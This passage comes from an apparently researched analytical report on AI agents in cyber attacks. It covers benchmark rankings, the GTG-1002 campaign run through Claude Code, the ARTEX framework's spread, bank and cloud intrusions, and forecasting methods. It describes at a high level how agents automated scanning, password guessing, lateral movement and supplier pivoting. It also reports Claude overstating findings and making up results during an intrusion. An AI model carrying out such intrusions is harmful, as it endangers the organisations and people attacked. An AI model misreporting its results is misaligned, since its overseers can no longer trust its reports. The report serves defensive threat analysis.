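| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0 | 34 | 17 | Initial access |

Kimi K3 ranks one point above GLM-5.2, even though only GLM-5.2 took over the network. A company worried about intruders who use published flaws should probably look at the progress column first. DeepSeek V4-Flash is of interest because the FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common in attackers' copies of ARTEX. By itself, V4-Flash got into the network but no further.

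ARTEX's users, however, don't run the model by itself. Booz Allen gave the models no framework so that it could compare them on their own. In a separate test, it connected Claude Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, to attack software that supplied tools and memory, and the combination rivalled Mythos. Sonnet 5 had ranked fifteenth of the 18 models without such help. This agrees with the RedTeamLLM results and means that the low scores in the ranking may greatly understate what attackers can do with the same models.

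Booz Allen has an interest in alarming results. Its report urges the United States to speed up the development of AI agents for attack and defence, and the firm sells that kind of work. The ranking's name, "Cyber Weapon Index", also suits a seller. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and the finding that 17 of 18 models couldn't reliably complete the attack was far from the most alarming result the firm could have reported. The recommendations and the forecast that most models will catch up within six months deserve more suspicion than the test logs. Booz Allen has since published an updated edition that adds newer models and replaces parts of the August ranking.

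### No agreed way to measure

The models don't always rank in the same order on the two sets of tests. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.5. In Booz Allen's test, GLM-5.2 got further than Claude Opus 4.8, a later and presumably stronger model, which stopped after obtaining login details. The difference in networks may fully explain this, but safeguards may also have played a part. Booz Allen found that OpenAI's general model refused a task that a version tuned for security work carried out, so a low score in its ranking can mean either that a model refused a task or that it couldn't do it.

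An outsider can't easily decide which ranking to trust. There are "no widely accepted frameworks" for evaluating AI's cyber abilities or tracking how they change, according to *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. This is a key takeaway from a rapid consultation with experts, a format in which the Academies make no formal findings. They add that the abilities are advancing faster than the means of measuring them. For example, AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it at the first attempt. AISI can still compare the two Astra models by speed and cost, but no longer by success rate.

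*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a separate test published in June with a set of ranges that anyone can use, found that leading models could complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks but were far from reliable over a whole intrusion. Their results varied widely between runs, and they left warning signs when they faced defences. The Astra results are newer and much more consistent, but they come from a different network without active defenders, so they don't show how much more reliable models have become.

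GPT-6 Astra's scores vary greatly with the test. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave it 226 challenges based on real systems, and it solved 86 of them (38%), according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The same model solved Zero Energy on every attempt. Neither figure is the model's chance of breaking into a particular company. The comparison with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is more dependable because Astra did better on both tests. Sol solved 34 of Irregular's challenges and never solved Zero Energy.

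## What has happened when attackers used AI agents?

Investigators of a real break-in have to work from whatever the attacker left behind, whereas testers on a cyber range have a full record of what the agent did. The victim may never learn that an agent took part. Sometimes the company that supplied the model has the best record, as Anthropic did when it disclosed in November 2025 that intruders had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign.

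### The campaign Anthropic called GTG-1002

Anthropic labelled the intruders GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored them. They tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, inside their own framework, which assigned tasks and collected the results. Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025, closed the accounts and notified the organisations affected.

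Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as studying networks, looking for weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting through data. The human operators chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to attack and how much data to take.

The percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on what counts as a unit of work. An ordinary scanner may send 99% of the traffic in an intrusion, but that doesn't mean it did 99% of the work. If the operators made the decisions that required judgement, their 10 to 20% of the work may have included most of the skill. The estimate is good evidence that the attackers saved a lot of labour, but much weaker evidence of how much expertise they would have needed without the model.

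Security researchers outside Anthropic objected that the company hadn't published the technical traces others would need to look for the same intruders, so nobody could check its account independently. They also noted that the attackers had relied mostly on well-known open-source tools, and that criminals were automating such tools long before language models existed. Some doubted that attackers could get such dependable work from a model that often frustrated its legitimate users. Others noted that Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting its model as powerful and its monitoring as effective.

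The missing traces are the most serious of these problems, because Anthropic's own statements are the only evidence for the link to China and the number of successful break-ins. The familiar tools matter less, because agents normally work by running ordinary tools, so finding them isn't evidence against the use of an agent.

Anthropic's account also supports some of the doubts about reliability. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up results. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But this was a 2025 model, and current models may make these errors less often.

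### Hundreds of firewalls and no new flaw

In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal, or possibly a small group, had broken into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries in a little over a month. These devices, made by Fortinet, control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Amazon found that the attacker got in through management pages that the owners had left open to the internet, protected only by weak passwords, and didn't use any published or undisclosed flaw in the devices.

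The attacker used commercial AI services to plan the campaign and write software for it. Amazon judged that the attacker had limited technical skill and would previously have needed a larger or more skilled team to reach so many victims. On some networks, the attacker also copied account databases and looked for backups, which is common preparation for ransomware. The attacker tended to give up on well-protected networks and move to easier ones.

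The campaign is weaker evidence about autonomous agents than GTG-1002, since much of the AI's help consisted of plans and code that a person then used. It is more useful as evidence about scale because the attacker relied on volume, much like the imagined criminal with 400 firms to try. But the count of 600 breached devices leaves out failed attempts, so it can't be used to estimate how likely any particular firewall was to be breached.

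### The release and spread of ARTEX

The FortiGate attacker had to assemble a set of tools with AI's help. By the end of that summer, anyone could download ARTEX, a framework with much of that work already done. A developer using the name Autumn-27 had published it on GitHub. The FBI dates the release to July, while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates it to August. These dates may be only days apart, since TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* gives late July. The same developer had written ScopeSentry, a popular Chinese tool for finding an organisation's systems and scanning them for weaknesses. Researchers at Censys, a company that maps the internet, described ARTEX as a layer of AI agents on top of that kind of tool.

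Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks. According to TechRadar, Censys found that one of them had left working files open to the internet in mid-August, about seven weeks before the security company CrowdStrike reported on the same attacker on 7 October. The developer removed the code the next day, denied responsibility for any crimes and said ARTEX would continue as a closed-source product.

By then the developer no longer controlled the code. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that an English translation appeared on GitHub on the day of the removal. By 24 November users had made more than 6,900 copies of the translation and given it nearly 18,500 stars, about ten times as many as the FBI had estimated for the original. After the removal, researchers counted between 900 and 1,300 new ARTEX consoles a week on the internet, up from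 fewer than ten a week in August.

CrowdStrike had published its findings only a day before the removal, and the publicity would probably have attracted users even if the developer had done nothing, so the figures don't establish that the removal backfired. They do show that withdrawing the code after ten weeks failed to stop its spread. A threat model should therefore treat a widely copied framework as permanently available, even if its developer withdraws it.

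### The South Korean banks

CrowdStrike's October report was about attacks on several South Korean financial institutions between late September and early October, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The targets included Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank. According to the FBI's notice of 13 November, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the attacker took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

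CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traced the campaign to servers that the attacker controlled. The attacker had carelessly left folders on them open to anyone, and their contents included records of the agents' sessions, ARTEX settings and notes that the software had saved for later use. These files gave investigators some of the inside view that Anthropic had obtained of GTG-1002 from its own records.

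Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) also identifies the models from the files. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, which the attacker probably bought through a reseller. The attacker also used Claude Code, and at least some of those sessions ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Claude Code can run on other companies' models, so headlines about "Claude agents" don't establish that a Claude model was used in the attacks.

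The Korean attacker's use of DeepSeek helps check the laboratory results. In Booz Allen's test, an earlier Flash model got into a company network but no further. The attacker stole data with a slightly newer version. The framework may have helped, but the targets may also have been easier. TechRadar reports that the attacker entered one bank through a loan inquiry service for brokers and another through a mobile system for employees. If those services could already retrieve customers' records, the attacker may not have needed to move through the rest of the network.

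The attacker's identity and motive remain uncertain. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker may be a 26-year-old in the Chinese province of Guangdong but couldn't confirm it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*. The FBI describes the campaign as financially motivated, but Bot Mutiny reports that the records contained no specific plan to make money. If one person did carry out the campaign, it would support the view that ARTEX lets individuals attack several large targets at once, though it wouldn't show how much skill that person already had.

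### ConnectWise and its customers

A second incident began with ConnectWise, which sells software to companies that manage other firms' computers. Intruders compromised customers of its Cloud Backup service. Microsoft linked the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China. According to TechRadar, the group used ARTEX to automate scanning, password guessing and the abuse of permissions that customers had granted to cloud applications.

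The FBI says the intruders tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, which are customers' separate areas within a cloud service. It doesn't say how many they entered, so the number of victims could be much smaller. At the peak, the intruders made 2,900 attempts a minute. Some of Microsoft's customers reportedly lost control of privileged accounts in less than three hours.

The FBI's three-hour figure applies to "some intrusions", measured from initial targeting to privileged access, so it describes the fast cases and can't serve as an average. Canadian officials reported incidents with the same timing (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*), but these may overlap with the FBI's cases. Estimating the time saved would require data on comparable intrusions without an agent, which neither agency supplies. Three hours is still short enough to matter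 to an organisation that investigates alerts only during office hours.

Unlike the Korean case, the ConnectWise case involved a state-linked group, which presumably had other ways to guess passwords and scan networks. Its use of ARTEX, a free program, suggests that ARTEX helps even attackers who could manage without it, mainly by saving them time.

### Other uses of the frameworks

Spies have also used ARTEX for wider campaigns. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group that ran it with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group's October campaign targeted more than 200 organisations, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). GTG-1002 had targeted about 30 a year earlier. The comparison is rough because security companies may define a target differently, and two campaigns can't establish a trend.

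Amazon found Chinese-linked groups using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services. Greig reports that the groups used the stolen access to pay for the models that searched for more credentials, so the operation financed itself. If many attackers can do this, estimates based on advertised model prices will overstate what an attack costs them. Resellers and stolen accounts also make misuse harder for model companies to trace. Anthropic could close the accounts it had linked to GTG-1002, but a provider that sees only a reseller's account may not know who is behind a request. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer has no accounts to close.

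The most important exception to the agencies' general picture may be a case involving a different framework, Cairn. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had apparently used it to discover a zero-day while breaking into several universities in Asia. Google also saw intruders use Cairn against American aerospace companies. Greig writes that the hackers "allegedly" found the zero-day, so the case is weaker evidence than a confirmed discovery, but it is consistent with the controlled tests in which recent models found flaws that nobody had planted.

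### Counting consoles

Newspapers and agencies have tried to convey the scale of the problem by counting ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which operators control the software. Researchers can recognise these consoles from outside because all copies share certain features. The counts range from about 815 to 8,427, and none is a count of attackers.

*ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports that Censys found 1,465 hosts, or machines on the internet, with exposed consoles. TechRadar reports that about 650 of them belonged to two groups of identically configured machines. Leaving those groups out gives about 815 distinct deployments. Each group might belong to one operator with hundreds of machines or to a hosting company offering copies to many customers, so the number of people involved could vary widely.

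Censys also stressed that some of the consoles weren't malicious, though TechRadar opens its article by calling them "malicious instances". About one in ten of the hosts, 155 in total, also ran other software common in cyber attacks. This suggests malicious use, but hired testers use some of the same software, so some of the 155 may belong to people working with permission. The count may also leave out attackers, since an attacker could easily run ARTEX on a machine with no other attack tools.

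Greig traces the FBI's figure of more than 1,600 to Censys's own research, so that figure and the Censys count should count as one line of evidence. The two numbers may come from slightly different dates.

The largest count, 8,427 internet addresses, comes from research by the security company Intezer, as described by The Hacker News. It includes every address that displayed an ARTEX console at any time between 1 June and 24 November, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the developer withdrew the code. A console that moves to a new server is counted again under its new address. The median console stayed reachable for eight days, and an operator who moved that often from the code's withdrawal until 24 November would be counted about six times.

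| Count | Who made it | What it includes | Why it isn't a count of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,465 | Censys, early November | Hosts with an exposed console | Some operators are testers, and about 650 hosts fall into two identical groups |
| About 815 | Censys, early November | Hosts outside those two groups | Testers remain, and one person may run several |
| Over 1,600 | FBI, citing Censys, early November | Exposed consoles | It has the same limits as the other Censys counts |
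| 8,427 | Intezer, 1 June to 24 November | Every address that displayed a console | It counts moved consoles again and includes many researchers |
| About 4,200 | Intezer, last week of the period | Addresses online during that week | It includes researchers, and one person may run several |

The 4,200 addresses online in the final week are probably a better guide to the current number of installations than the cumulative total. They also suggest growth since early November, although Censys and Intezer used different methods, and a week-long count includes consoles that were online for only a day or two.

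All these counts omit consoles that aren't visible from the internet. The software doesn't normally need a public page, so a careful operator can stay out of the data. Researchers, beginners and careless criminals are probably overrepresented, while well-organised state groups may be almost absent. The true number of attackers could be lower than any of these figures or higher than some of them. About 80% of the consoles with a readable title used Chinese and 19% used English, but the language depends on which version the operator installed, so it is a poor guide to nationality.

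The upward trend is more reliable than the individual counts, because researchers used the same method throughout the period and the same weaknesses affected the August and November figures. Repeated counting alone is unlikely to explain a rise from fewer than ten new consoles a week to about a thousand. The rise shows that many more people were trying the software, but it is unknown how many of them were breaking the law.

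### What the agencies have seen

Government warnings are useful evidence because agencies hear from victims and help to investigate. In its notice of 13 November, the FBI said that various attackers had used ARTEX since August against organisations in ten industries, from financial services to health care. It found the software particularly good at exploiting systems that get less attention than an organisation's main website, such as supplier portals and old services.

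The rise in AI-driven attacks that the NCSC reported in November came quickly. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks comparable to the summer's record rate of software fixes. The NCSC saw automated attempts to exploit one internet-facing service after another. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the intruder a foothold that an agent or a person could use later, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026). These footholds make incidents hard to classify, because an agent may start a break-in that a person finishes.

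CISA reported incidents involving five frameworks: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. That supports treating agentic offensive frameworks as a class, because removing ARTEX would leave attackers with four others. When Greig's publication asked how many federal agencies had suffered breaches, a CISA spokesperson declined to elaborate. The FBI broadened its warning on 5 December, describing "largely automated cyberattacks" on government and law enforcement, among other sectors, since at least October. Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI didn't name the American agencies involved or announce any arrests.

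None of these agencies has published a total or a success rate. One of the few official counts comes from Switzerland, where the national cyber agency has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents, according to ThreatRoundup. Companies that help victims recover told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. These figures, which Greig repeats, cover breaches of every kind, so they don't show how much of the increase AI caused.

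An FBI official said ARTEX had no apparent connection to November's computer problems at the National Security Agency, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft Outlook, among others, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026). A forecaster who counted these problems as AI attacks would have greatly overestimated the rise in such attacks.

### Can old techniques help new attackers?

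The FBI says ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. The NCSC says the tools provide no new capabilities, and CISA says they don't change attackers' techniques. These statements seem to conflict on a first reading.

The three agencies mostly answer different questions. The British agency compared the tools with what a typical attacker could already obtain, CISA described the methods and the weaknesses, and the FBI described who can now carry out the work. Guessing passwords across thousands of cloud customers is an old technique, but somebody used to have to write the software, keep it running and interpret the results. If an agent does all that, a person who couldn't have managed it before may be able to attempt it, even though a specialist reading the logs afterwards would recognise every step. ABC News reports that the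 FBI itself has described attackers using AI "to run familiar techniques at machine speed".

The agencies' statements are therefore compatible, but they aren't equally well supported. The FBI's claim about expertise has less public evidence than its wording suggests. Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda are not novices. The Korean attacker left files exposed, which indicates carelessness but not necessarily a lack of technical skill. Amazon's assessment of the FortiGate attacker is better evidence that AI helps people of limited ability, although that campaign succeeded against very weak protection and stalled against better defences. Flashpoint has seen beginners looking for tutors, which suggests that the software still requires some knowledge.

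For now, the evidence favours a modest version of the FBI's claim, that people with limited skill can use AI to attack many poorly protected systems and sometimes succeed. No public case has yet shown a true beginner taking over a well-defended organisation. Knowing what an attacker could do before obtaining ARTEX would help settle the question, but investigators rarely have that information.

CISA's statement covers the vulnerabilities that attackers target as well as their techniques, so the reported zero-day at the Asian universities would be an exception if investigators confirm it. One exception wouldn't disprove a statement about most incidents, but after the Zero Energy results, further exceptions wouldn't be very surprising.

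### People still choose the targets

No AI system in these cases decided by itself to attack a bank or a government. According to ThreatRoundup, people still pick the targets and supervise the frameworks' runs. The FBI says a human operator sets ARTEX's initial objective, after which ARTEX needs little human involvement. Anthropic described the same arrangement in GTG-1002, except that people made more decisions during the operation.

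But people may choose targets less carefully than before. As Roth argued, a shortage of skill no longer forces them to concentrate on the most valuable ones. A group that can send agents against 200 organisations can include some with little evidence that they are worth attacking.

The operator may also choose only the target organisation and leave the agent to find a way in. The FBI warns that agents can map the connections between companies and use a weaker supplier to reach a more valuable customer. The small firm that runs the loan portal for a bank's brokers therefore belongs in the bank's threat model, even if the operator has never heard of it.

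## How do analysts turn today's evidence into a forecast?

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 show what intruders did with the models and frameworks they had. To forecast the attacks of 2028, an analyst has to make assumptions about which conditions will change. Readers can check the forecast later only if the analyst writes those assumptions down.

### The steps of a forecast

Most published forecasts follow some or all of the same six steps. The example here is an invented forecast about criminals who can't yet run an attack framework themselves.

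1. State the present evidence. In November 2026 beginners on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors.
2. Name the actor. The forecast concerns criminals with money but little technical skill.
3. State what must change. Somebody has to sell a service that runs the framework for them.
4. Set a date, such as the end of 2027.
5. Attach a probability, such as 65%.
6. List the signs that would confirm or refute the forecast. A police raid on such a service would confirm it. If beginners were still looking for tutors in late 2027 and nobody had found a service, the forecast would look wrong.

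Few published forecasts include all six. In May 2025, for example, the NCSC judged that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. That judgement has an actor, a date and a probability. But the agency listed no signs to watch for and didn't define "advanced", so readers could disagree about whether a particular attack proved it wrong.

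### What "unlikely" means

When the NCSC calls something unlikely, it means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%. The scale comes from the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for the British government's intelligence analysts. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives seven terms:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
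| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts express probabilities in words because a figure such as 55% would look more precise than their evidence allows. The yardstick gives those words a shared meaning, so that readers don't each supply their own. On this scale, "realistic possibility" means a chance of nearly 50%, though a reader could easily take it to mean just "perhaps".

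Many judgements are also conditional. The NCSC saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming that defences lagged or didn't change. Suppose there is a 60% chance that this condition is met, a 45% chance of greater vulnerability if it is, and no added risk otherwise. The overall chance is then 27% (0.6 × 0.45), which is "unlikely", so leaving out the condition changes the forecast.

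A scenario that requires several developments can be unlikely even when each one is likely. If an attack depends on three independent developments, each with a 70% chance, the chance of all three is about 34%.

PHIA has analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, separately from how likely they think an event is. The rating reflects the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. An analyst with ten years of ransom records and one with a single anonymous tip might both call an attack likely, but the second analyst's judgement could change overnight. High confidence in forecasts about AI is hard to justify even when the information is good, because the subject changes so quickly.

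Another of PHIA's standards requires analysts to separate judgements that rely on information from those that rely only on assumptions. Koch's 2026 paper on the industrialisation of cyber offence similarly divides its forecast into confident and speculative claims.

### Koch's forecast for 2026 to 2028

Koch's May 2026 paper draws on government assessments, security companies' reports, academic studies of agents and advisories about the Copy Fail flaw. Koch ran no tests for it. Koch looked for conclusions that different kinds of evidence supported, rather than averaging figures that measure different things.

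The forecast depends on Koch's idea of attack compression, that agents make the steps of an intrusion cheaper. The paper gives no equation or prices, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a successful break-in at a mid-sized manufacturer earns a criminal €20,000 on average, and one attempt in 200 succeeds, so each attempt earns €100 on average. If an attempt takes €400 of skilled labour, the criminal loses money and looks for richer victims. If an agent cuts the cost to €20, the same manufacturer becomes worth attacking.

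Koch gives special attention to the Mittelstand, Germany's small and mid-sized firms, because many of them used to be too small to justify a tailored attack and few have security staff on duty at night. People who could never find a new flaw may pay for a service that adapts a published exploit and guides them through the rest. The paper calls this "capability packaging", and Koch doesn't expect it to make every petty criminal an expert.

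Later evidence suggests that Koch was right about the direction of costs. Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. That price covers one technical step. A criminal still has to turn access into money, and negotiating a ransom or laundering the payment may cost as much as before. The paper offers little evidence that the savings would exceed these other costs.

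### Do Koch's sources support the division?

Koch's forecast table sorts its predictions only by date, into three periods. It doesn't give probabilities or label any prediction as confident or speculative, so readers have to assume that later predictions are less certain.

The sources support Koch's confidence about the first six months. The NCSC considered it almost certain that AI would help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, and the Illinois researchers had shown an agent doing so in 2024. Koch also cites a 34% rise in vulnerability exploitation, reported by Verizon, and a CrowdStrike finding that 81% of hands-on intrusions used no malware. Both figures help show where companies are weak, but they are less relevant because neither isolates the effect of AI.

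The middle period, from November 2026 to November 2027, includes partly autonomous reconnaissance, which Claude had already done for GTG-1002 in September 2025. Koch's paper appeared six months after Anthropic's report on that campaign but doesn't cite it. Koch may have meant that such attacks would become common by 2027, and a single state-sponsored campaign doesn't establish that they are common. The table doesn't distinguish between when an ability first appears and when it becomes common, which can be years apart.

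The last period is the hardest to reconcile with the sources. Koch expects criminals to sell agent-run attacks as a service, and capable attackers to use AI to research vulnerabilities, between November 2027 and May 2029, which runs past the "2026–2028" in the forecast's title. A year earlier, the NCSC, Koch's most important source, had judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for vulnerability research. It also judged that skilled criminals were highly likely to work on selling AI tools as a service, in an assessment that ran only to 2027. The NCSC was more confident than Koch on both points and placed both changes earlier.

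Old evidence may be part of the reason. Three of the four academic studies of agents that Koch cites date from the first half of 2024, and the fourth is from June 2025. Koch concludes that current agents still fail at many real-world vulnerability tasks, but AISI had reported Mythos Preview's first complete network attacks a month before the paper came out. Koch does acknowledge, as a limitation, that public reporting may lag behind attackers' abilities.

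The sources would support assigning confidence by claim instead of by date. They justify high confidence that AI makes familiar attacks cheaper, but much less confidence about how quickly criminals will adopt it or how much more they will earn. How soon something might happen is a poor guide to how confidently analysts can predict it. A company can be almost certain that the supplier of an old server will stop issuing fixes in 2028, yet have no idea whether anyone will attack that server next week.

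Koch recommends revisiting the forecast as models, frameworks and regulation change, but doesn't say what evidence would count against it. The metrics proposed for company boards, such as how long it takes to install fixes, measure a company's defences, so they can't show whether the forecast about attackers was right.

### What attackers ask a model to do

An AI company can also forecast from its own records of misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 actions to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm.

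Most users wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, usually malware, and only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The user's technical skill and the number of techniques requested were only weakly correlated with risk (0.28 and 0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The kind of technique predicted risk better, since users who wanted help inside a victim's network tended to be the most dangerous.

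Guru and colleagues predict that requests for help with live intrusions will become too common to identify the most dangerous users, who will stand out instead by the framework they run Claude in. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56%, as more users asked for such help. The researchers' main example is GTG-1002, which received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, but its framework let Claude link the stages of an attack and carry them out.

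The forecast specifies what must change but includes no date or probability. Its evidence includes 13,873 actions but is thinner than it looks, because the claim about frameworks depends heavily on one campaign. The scoring system also gives the most weight to activities such as lateral movement, which partly explains their association with high scores. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk. The records don't cover attackers who avoided detection or used another company's model.

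The release of ARTEX a month later complicates the prediction. In Anthropic's example, the attackers had built their own framework, which took skill. Once a capable framework is free, having one is little evidence of an attacker's skill. Investigators may have to look instead at how the attacker modified the software or what stolen access they used with it.

Koch's forecast puts more convincing phishing in its first period. In the same Anthropic data, phishing became 8.6% less common between the two halves of the year, while searching for accounts inside networks became 8.9% more common. This suggests that some attackers had moved on to later stages before the forecast period began, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because phishers may have used other models.

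### Working back from a future system

Unlike Koch and Anthropic, who both begin with things that have happened, Ee, Rosen and colleagues begin with a system that doesn't exist yet. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes AI that could run a whole cyber campaign without meaningful human direction, at the level of today's top criminal or state-linked groups. They call such a system a HACCA.

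*When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article about the report, sets the minimum standard for a HACCA as the ability to carry out an operation that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and costs at least a million dollars. Its example is the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks copying the security clearance files of millions of people.

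The article then looks for parts of such a system that already exist. It treats GTG-1002 as a possible case of a state trying them out. It also cites tests by Irregular, in which leading models scored close to zero on expert-level challenges until mid-2025 and reached 60% by late autumn. By extending such trends, it concludes that HACCAs "could be technically feasible even before the end of the decade".

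Starting from the future helps an analyst see which present limits matter most. Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the invasion as the attackers used up their initial technical resources, according to research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, cited by Just Security. Skilled operators are also scarce, and a HACCA would remove much of that limit by doing the work of a whole organisation, with many copies running at once. The method also covers dangers that have no precedent in the incident record. Ee and colleagues consider an operator losing control of an agent, and an agent's attack accidentally setting off a nuclear crisis.

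But the existence of the parts doesn't show how long it will take to put them together. As the article argues, states have strong incentives to try to build a HACCA, but those incentives don't establish when they would succeed. The phrase "could be technically feasible" also gives no probability. PHIA discourages such wording because readers can't tell whether it means 5% or 60%.

The article is more useful on which warning signs to watch for. It recommends testing models on realistic, multi-stage attacks, tracking which groups obtain the technology, and making HACCAs a formal priority for American intelligence collection. It also recommends keeping the tests private, because developers who trained their models to pass them would be building the ability the tests were meant to detect.

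### Extending a trend

To estimate when AI will reach a given capability, forecasters often extrapolate from past test results. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks the model can complete with a given reliability. Under AISI's test conditions, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

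In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, which is still the latest doubling time it has published. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

A small change in the doubling time makes a large difference to a forecast. Over *m* months with a doubling time of *d* months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(m/d). Here is the growth over two years:

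| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth | A 16-minute horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3 | 8-fold | About 2 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.1 | 34-fold | About 9 hours |
| 4 months | 6 | 64-fold | About 17 hours |

Over two years, halving the doubling time from eight months to four makes the projected growth eight times larger. The uncertainty within a single estimate also matters. AISI found that leaving out any one model would move its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months to somewhere between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over two years, that range gives between 28-fold and 58-fold growth.

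The forecast also depends on the year the trend starts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by the research firm Lyptus, which measured a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. Over two years, the trend since 2019 implies about fivefold growth, and the trend since 2024 implies about eighteenfold. An analyst who uses the recent trend assumes that whatever sped up progress after 2024 will last.

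The measurements are also becoming less reliable. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. To keep results comparable, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which understates what the models can do. Without the limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. AISI's harder ranges can detect further progress, but it has too few of them to calculate a doubling time.

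Despite these uncertainties, a trend can still help check a forecast reached another way. One such forecast is that HACCAs could arrive before the end of the decade. Twenty hackers each working 160 hours a month for three months put in 9,600 hours. In May 2026, the newer Mythos Preview completed an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours in six of ten attempts. The gap is 480-fold, or nearly nine doublings. At four months per doubling, models would close it in about three years, by spring 2029. At eight months, it would take almost six years, until spring 2032.

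The calculation is crude because twenty people working in parallel for three months aren't doing one very long task, and the network that Mythos Preview attacked had no defenders. But it shows that the forecast depends on the faster rate continuing. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. A 64-fold increase in task length also wouldn't necessarily produce 64 times as many successful attacks.

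### How long before anyone can download it?

Trends in the best models mostly describe closed models, but defenders also need to know when open-weight models will have the same abilities. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models match the abilities of closed models on cyber tasks four to seven months later.

A good test of that estimate came in December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with an Anthropic model from June. Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, so the delay was about five months. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed an attack on one simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. With so few attempts, the difference means little.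 Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

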